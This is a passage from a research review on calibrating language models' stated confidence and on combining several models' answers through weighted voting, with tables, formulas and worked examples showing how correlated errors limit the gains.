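| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
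| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.255 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

CalibSFT alone matched RLCR's ECE on maths. On other subjects, it lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so the confidence scores were closer to actual accuracy on average but separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Adding RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.71. CalibSFT also lowered the ECE of four other reinforcement-learning methods that reward calibration. In Gemma 4 E2B, it cut the average ECE after RLCR from 0.234 to 0.125 over six tests.

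*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports the same bunching of numbers after RLCR, but attributes it to the use of written numbers. Reinforcement learning draws one number at a time and scores it, so it can't directly calculate how a slightly different number would have scored. The paper proposes a confidence readout that training can adjust directly. ConfTuner avoids this drawback while still using written numbers, because it scores the probabilities of all of them at once, but it doesn't reward better answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses written confidence, and has the model state it for both its reasoning and its answer.

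A failed experiment on Gemma 3 4B shows how much low confidence targets matter in training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, April 2026) describes the preregistered study. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set each question's target confidence, between 5% and 95%. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions where its most common answer was right, so nearly all the remaining targets were high. After training, AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the preregistered plan called for stopping.

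Cacioli then restored the 893 excluded questions, which was not part of the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, better than the 0.701 from a measure based on token probabilities. AUROC was only 0.501 when Cacioli shuffled the targets between questions, so the model had learned more than a new format. But the model now rated almost every answer "5%" or "95%". The answers rated "5%" were right 22% of the time and those rated "95%" were right 77% of the time, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Overall accuracy was still only 49.7%. This version of the model can roughly detect errors, but the result comes from one small model and one training run, and someone would have to repeat it under a new plan to confirm it.

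### When reasoning improves self-rating

Most reasoning models are trained with rewards for right answers, and these rewards don't depend on the confidence the models state. Yet some of these models judge their own answers much more accurately than ordinary assistants do. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares related models with different training. The table shows the ECE of their stated confidence on competition maths, graduate-level science (GPQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The last column gives the number of questions they declined to answer in SimpleQA and a second factual test.

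| Model | Maths | Science | Facts | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | 0.752 | 0.411 | 0.623 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, trained on another model's reasoning | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.702 | 76 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, the same plus reinforcement learning | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.624 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3, general assistant | 0.570 | 0.354 | 0.515 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning model | 0.136 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 81 |

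Much of the gain on maths came from accuracy, which rose from 10% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model to 66% for R1-Distill. But accuracy can't explain the further improvement from R1-Distill to Skywork, which was right less often (51%) and still had a lower ECE and a much higher AUROC (0.93 compared with 0.81).

Results were different on factual questions, where the two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models almost stopped answering "I don't know", without getting many more answers right. When R1-Distill answered factual questions that the instruction-tuned model had declined, it was right 3.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.717. A model can check a calculation by working through it again, but more reasoning does little to help it recall a date it never learned. DeepSeek-R1 did improve on factual questions, perhaps because it is much larger, though it also declined fewer questions than DeepSeek-V3.

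These results seem to conflict with those of Damani and colleagues, whose model learned nothing about its own reliability from a reward for right answers. The length of the reasoning may explain the difference. Their model wrote about 92 tokens per HotpotQA question, while Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 32,000. Long reasoning can include checks and failed attempts, and the model can base its confidence on these even if the reward doesn't require it to.

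More reasoning on a particular question isn't always better, however. On science questions, Zeng and colleagues found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy and lower confidence, probably because harder questions take more work. ECE showed no clear trend up to 10,000 tokens, then rose modestly in the smaller models. DeepSeek-R1 lowered its confidence more on long attempts, and its ECE stayed low. Damani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mei and colleagues, which found that reasoning models can become more overconfident as they reason more deeply.

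### Feedback without training

A model might also correct its confidence after seeing its own record, with no change to its parameters. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models answer 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and state their confidence each time. At 90% confidence, a right answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, a right answer earned 60 and a wrong one lost 187. The prompt for each new question contained the full record, including a running label such as "overconfident", and an instruction to think step by step.

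The table shows the average ECE on academic questions, trivia and school maths.

| Model | Plain prompt | Record only | Step-by-step only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.534 | 0.474 | 0.231 | 0.176 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.151 | 0.118 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| o3-mini | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.087 |

Most of the improvement for Llama and Gemma came from thinking step by step, which also made them far more accurate. On school maths, Llama's accuracy rose from 13% with the plain prompt to 82% with the full method. Telling gpt-oss 20B and o3-mini, which are already reasoning models, to think step by step slightly raised their ECE. The record had a smaller but more consistent effect, lowering ECE in all four models with or without that instruction.

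The points themselves may matter little. Fang and colleagues also tried a linear score, which gives c − 0.25 for a right answer at confidence c and −(c − 0.25) for a wrong one. They call this rule strictly proper, but if p is the probability of being right, the expected score is (2p − 1)(c − 0.25), so a player with p above 0.5 should always claim the highest confidence allowed. The linear score still worked almost as well, with an average ECE only 0.011 higher. The models were probably responding to the evidence of past overconfidence, or simply to the label, rather than working out how to maximise their score. A record with false labels would help to separate these explanations.

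### Does the calibration transfer?

Training on one subject usually improves calibration on others, but by less. RLCR gave Qwen2.5 7B an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the six other tests, while its AUROC was 0.69 and 0.68. On the other tests, the model's confidence scores still separated better answers from worse ones about as well, but they no longer matched its accuracy. The similar AUROC suggests that a few questions with known answers from a new subject might be enough to correct the scores.

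Long answers are harder to rate because one answer can contain both true and false statements. The available evidence on transfer comes from training models on long answers and testing them on short ones. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to add a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long factual answer. The training questions covered people, places and other things that users had asked chatbots about. The table gives a version of ECE that allows for partly true sentences, with the answer text held fixed.

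| Test | Untrained | Trained on example scores | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training questions | 0.060 | 0.152 | 0.025 |
| Biographies | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.042 |
| People, cities, films and companies | 0.237 | 0.259 | 0.062 |

The calibration transferred well to the two new collections, though all three involve the same sort of encyclopedic description. The untrained model's low figure in the first row is misleading, because its scores correlated at only 0.09 with how true the sentences were. Reinforcement learning raised the correlation to 0.57.

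Training on example scores improved the correlation but not the calibration. Ordinary next-token training treats every wrong number as equally wrong, so it doesn't teach the model that 9 is closer to 10 than 0 is. For one false sentence, the model trained this way had 0 and 10 as its two most likely scores, while the model trained by reinforcement learning had 2, then 3. On short trivia questions, the models trained by reinforcement learning did nearly as well as an earlier method that used much more training data.

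The training methods also work in several model families, but researchers trained each model separately, so this doesn't show that one model's calibration carries over to another. However, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its average ECE over five tests was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings. Nearly all of the gain came from HotpotQA and the questions about misconceptions, where GPT-4o was most overconfident. On school maths and the questions with implicit reasoning steps, the much smaller Llama model's ratings were about as well calibrated as GPT-4o's.

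## Can agreement or confidence be used to pool the answers of several models?

A user who asks several models the same question can count their votes equally or give some models more weight. Weighting should help if the models differ in accuracy or in how well they rate their own answers. How much it helps depends largely on whether the models make different mistakes.

### How much each vote should count

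Suppose a question has two options, both equally likely at first, and the models' errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, a vote from a model with accuracy x multiplies the odds of its answer by x ÷ (1 − x). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is a weighted vote in which each model's weight is

log(x ÷ (1 − x))

With natural logarithms, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of log 9 = 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets log 1.5 = 0.41. If the 90% model answers "yes" and two 60% models answer "no", "yes" wins by 2.20 to 0.81. The odds are 9 to 2.25, so "yes" has an 80% chance of being right. A plain majority vote would choose "no". Over many questions, majority voting would be right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the best model alone.

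In this example the weighted vote follows the best model. With four models at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the three weaker ones have a combined weight of 2.64 and can outvote the best one when they all disagree with it. This raises the pool's accuracy to 91.2%, so a weighted vote can be more accurate than its best member. Averaging several models' scores, by contrast, cannot produce a lead larger than the largest one among them.

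For questions with K options, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derived the weight

log((K − 1) × x ÷ (1 − x))

With four options, the 90% model has a weight of 3.30 and still outweighs two 60% models, whose combined weight is 3.01. Three 60% models that agree would outweigh it, whereas with two options it would take six. Agreement counts for more with more options because models that err independently will often pick different wrong ones.

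If a model's confidence is well calibrated, it can replace x, so that the model's weight varies from question to question. But an overconfident model would then get too much weight. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time but always reports 99% confidence would get a weight of 4.60 instead of 0.41, enough to outvote two models that are right 90% of the time and report 90% confidence.

### What shared errors do to the weights

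On a two-option question, six independent models that are each right 60% of the time should outvote one model that is right 90% of the time if all six agree. If the six are copies of one model, their combined weight should be only 0.41, but the formula still gives them 2.43. The pool would then follow the copies on every question and be right only 60% of the time.

Most cases lie between independence and copying. A common way to describe them is the effective number of votes. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

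n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The effective number of independent votes from n models is n when their errors are uncorrelated and 1 when their errors are identical. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models made predictions about the same stocks on the same dates. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

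### Weighting votes by stated confidence

*RECONCILE* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) was an early attempt to pool the answers of different models by confidence. ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 each answered a question, explained the answer and stated their confidence. They then read one another's responses and revised their own over up to three rounds. The final vote weighted each answer by the model's confidence, adjusted the same way for every task.

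The full method correctly answered 79.0% of 100 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require implicit reasoning steps. Accuracy was 77.7% without confidence scores and 72.2% when three copies of ChatGPT replaced the three different models. Using different models therefore seems to have mattered much more than using confidence scores, which added about one correct answer.

Much of the gain also came from the discussion rather than the vote. Before the models saw each other's answers, the weighted vote scored 74.3%, barely more than Claude 2's 73.7%. Discussion can spread a good argument, but models also conform to their peers' answers, so their final votes are no longer independent.

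### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The best weights depend on each model's accuracy, which a user normally learns by grading its answers. Ai and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in October 2025, instead estimate accuracy from how often the models agree. With two options and independent errors, the rate a at which models with accuracies x and y agree satisfies

2a − 1 = (2x − 1) × (2y − 1)

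Three models give three such equations, one for each pair, which is enough to solve for each model's accuracy. For example, if one model were right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the first would agree with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two would agree with each other 52% of the time. Solving the equations with these agreement rates recovers the original accuracies.

Shared errors can badly distort the results of this calculation. If the two weaker models are copies of each other, they agree 100% of the time, while each still agrees with the best model 58% of the time. The equations then give an accuracy of 100% for the copies and 58% for the best model.

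Another of their methods adapts the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec and colleagues designed for human crowds in 2017. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% wrongly say yes, but the average prediction was that 92% would. "No" gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule picks "no". The rule works here because the people who know the answer also expect most others to get it wrong.

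Ai and colleagues use past answers, rather than models' own predictions, to calculate how likely one model is to give an answer when another gives it. They also reverse part of the rule by calculating the expected votes as if each model had given a different answer. This favours models that regularly agree with others, which makes sense if models agree because they are right.

They tested the methods on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The tasks were to predict which of two responses people preferred (UltraFeedback), answer exam questions (MMLU) and predict which women would drop out of a maternal health programme. The table shows accuracy.

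| Task | Majority vote | Reversed popularity rule | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Maternal health | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

One version of the estimated weights beat majority voting in 47 of 48 cases (16 combinations of models on each of the three tasks). But the best single model still had the highest accuracy on MMLU, and adding four weaker models from the same families reduced the weighted pool's MMLU accuracy to between 88.5% and 88.6%.

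On MMLU questions where at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option, weighting raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%, a larger gain than on the full test.

### When agreement, confidence and predictions all fail

In March 2026, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, reported much worse results. They used five open models: Gemma 3 4B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 235B. Each model answered each question 25 times, giving a pool of 125 votes. The questions all had two possible answers and came from four sources:

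- 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam
- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 commonsense questions from Com2Sense
- 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training cutoffs

The researchers compared a majority vote, the most confident answer, votes weighted by stated confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. None consistently beat a single answer. On the forecasting questions, every rule did about as well as guessing, much as the models in Douven's forecasting study did no better than answering 50%.

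Agreement failed because the models often preferred the same wrong answer. Asking one model a question repeatedly and taking the majority answer can make this worse. If a model is right 45% of the time on a question, the majority of 25 answers will be right only about 31% of the time. On Com2Sense, GPT-OSS 120B's individual answers were right 65.0% of the time, but its majority answers were right 41.2% of the time. Voting slightly improved the accuracy of Qwen3 235B, whose individual answers were more accurate.

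Weighting answers by stated confidence failed because confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, and about equally related to how many other answers agreed. It therefore tended to give more weight to the popular answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

Predicted popularity had a similar problem. The models were good at predicting how others would vote, but the surprisingly popular rule also needs a minority that knows the truth and expects the majority to be wrong. On the Humanity's Last Exam questions, always choosing the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. On the other tests, this did about as well as guessing, so reversing the rule isn't a general solution.

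The exam result is weak evidence about ordinary questions. Its makers selected questions that leading models got wrong, so the popular answer to a yes-or-no question is usually wrong, and any rule that favors popular answers will do badly. The other tests were small. At 80% accuracy, 100 questions give a margin of error of about 8 points, so the experiment could easily have missed gains as large as those Ai and colleagues found.

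### How often different families make the same mistakes

Larger studies confirm that models from different developers share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Using a measure that adjusts for accuracy, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

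Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Weighting votes by accuracy added only 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because the models were about equally accurate.

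When the models all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed.

Choosing models from different families helped only a little. Pairs from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the highest correlation was between a Claude model and a Gemini model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may change little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

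p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the figure measured within families using one kind of probe, both models accept the same 9.8% of false claims. With 0.26, the figure for different families, that share falls to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 4.2%, so accuracy matters more than family here.

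### Whether shared training data explain it

Shared training data are a natural explanation, since developers train on much of the same public text, but none of these studies tested it by training otherwise identical models on separate data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists overlapping data, similar preference tuning and similar model designs as possible causes, but doesn't separate their effects. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but such correlations can arise without shared false beliefs. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so the errors of two models that always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1.

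Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried to remove knowledge from the comparison by showing models random strings of characters and asking them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this, but models trained on similar text might have learned similar responses to meaningless input.

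Preference tuning makes copies of one model more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error correlation between copies of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after preference tuning. Tuning that makes a model's answers less random would have this effect even if it taught no new mistakes, so the result doesn't explain the correlation of 0.40 that the researchers found between models from four different families.

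Some of the measured correlation between models' errors arises because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of the questions are hard, and two models are each right on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each group. They will both be wrong on the same question 13% of the time, compared with the 9% expected if their errors were independent across all questions at their overall accuracy of 70%. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the excess agreement between models and sometimes reversed it. However, they had to infer difficulty from the models' own failures, so a mistake shared by all the models would make a question look hard.

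Agreement on a hard question is weak evidence that the answer is right, whether the models share a misconception or the question is just difficult. The distinction therefore matters less for pooling answers than for explaining the correlation.

### When a weighted vote can work

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible, because weights help when some models are more accurate than others and their errors differ enough for the better answers to stand out. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), where the voters were different prompts, weighting by accuracy added 4.4 points when the voters' accuracy varied widely and 1.1 points when it was similar. Both figures are optimistic, because the researchers set the weights using the test questions.

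A vote among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy. On one set of science questions, at least one model was always right when the options were listed, but every model failed on 10 of 79 questions when they were not.

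Whether pooling seems to help also depends on what it is compared with. Ai and colleagues found that weighting answers usually beat a majority vote, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that pooling usually didn't beat a single answer. Chen's results suggest choosing models of similar accuracy. Plain votes among three models of unequal accuracy did worse on average than the best of the three, but on one test, different models of similar accuracy beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 points.

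### What to check before trusting a pooled confidence

If three models agree and each is 80% confident, the odds that their answer is right would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%, if the models were independent. If they are effectively copies of each other, the chance is still only 80%. We can't tell from the confidence scores alone which figure is closer.

A user can therefore estimate confidence better by measuring how often unanimous answers are correct than by multiplying the models' odds. This requires grading the models' answers to a few hundred questions like those they will be asked, with each model answering before it sees the others' answers. In Kohli's experiment, this method would have given a confidence of about 91% instead of nearly 100%.

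The user can use the same questions to check whether each model's confidence is calibrated, how often all the models get the same question wrong, and whether the pooled answers are more accurate than the best single model's. The user should choose the best model and set any weights on one half of the questions, then test them on the other half. Testing them on the questions used to choose them would favour a model or weights that happened to fit those questions.

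A user can look for contradictions without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about each claim in pairs of opposites, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept only the false claim, they also share an error, but the check misses it because their answers are consistent.
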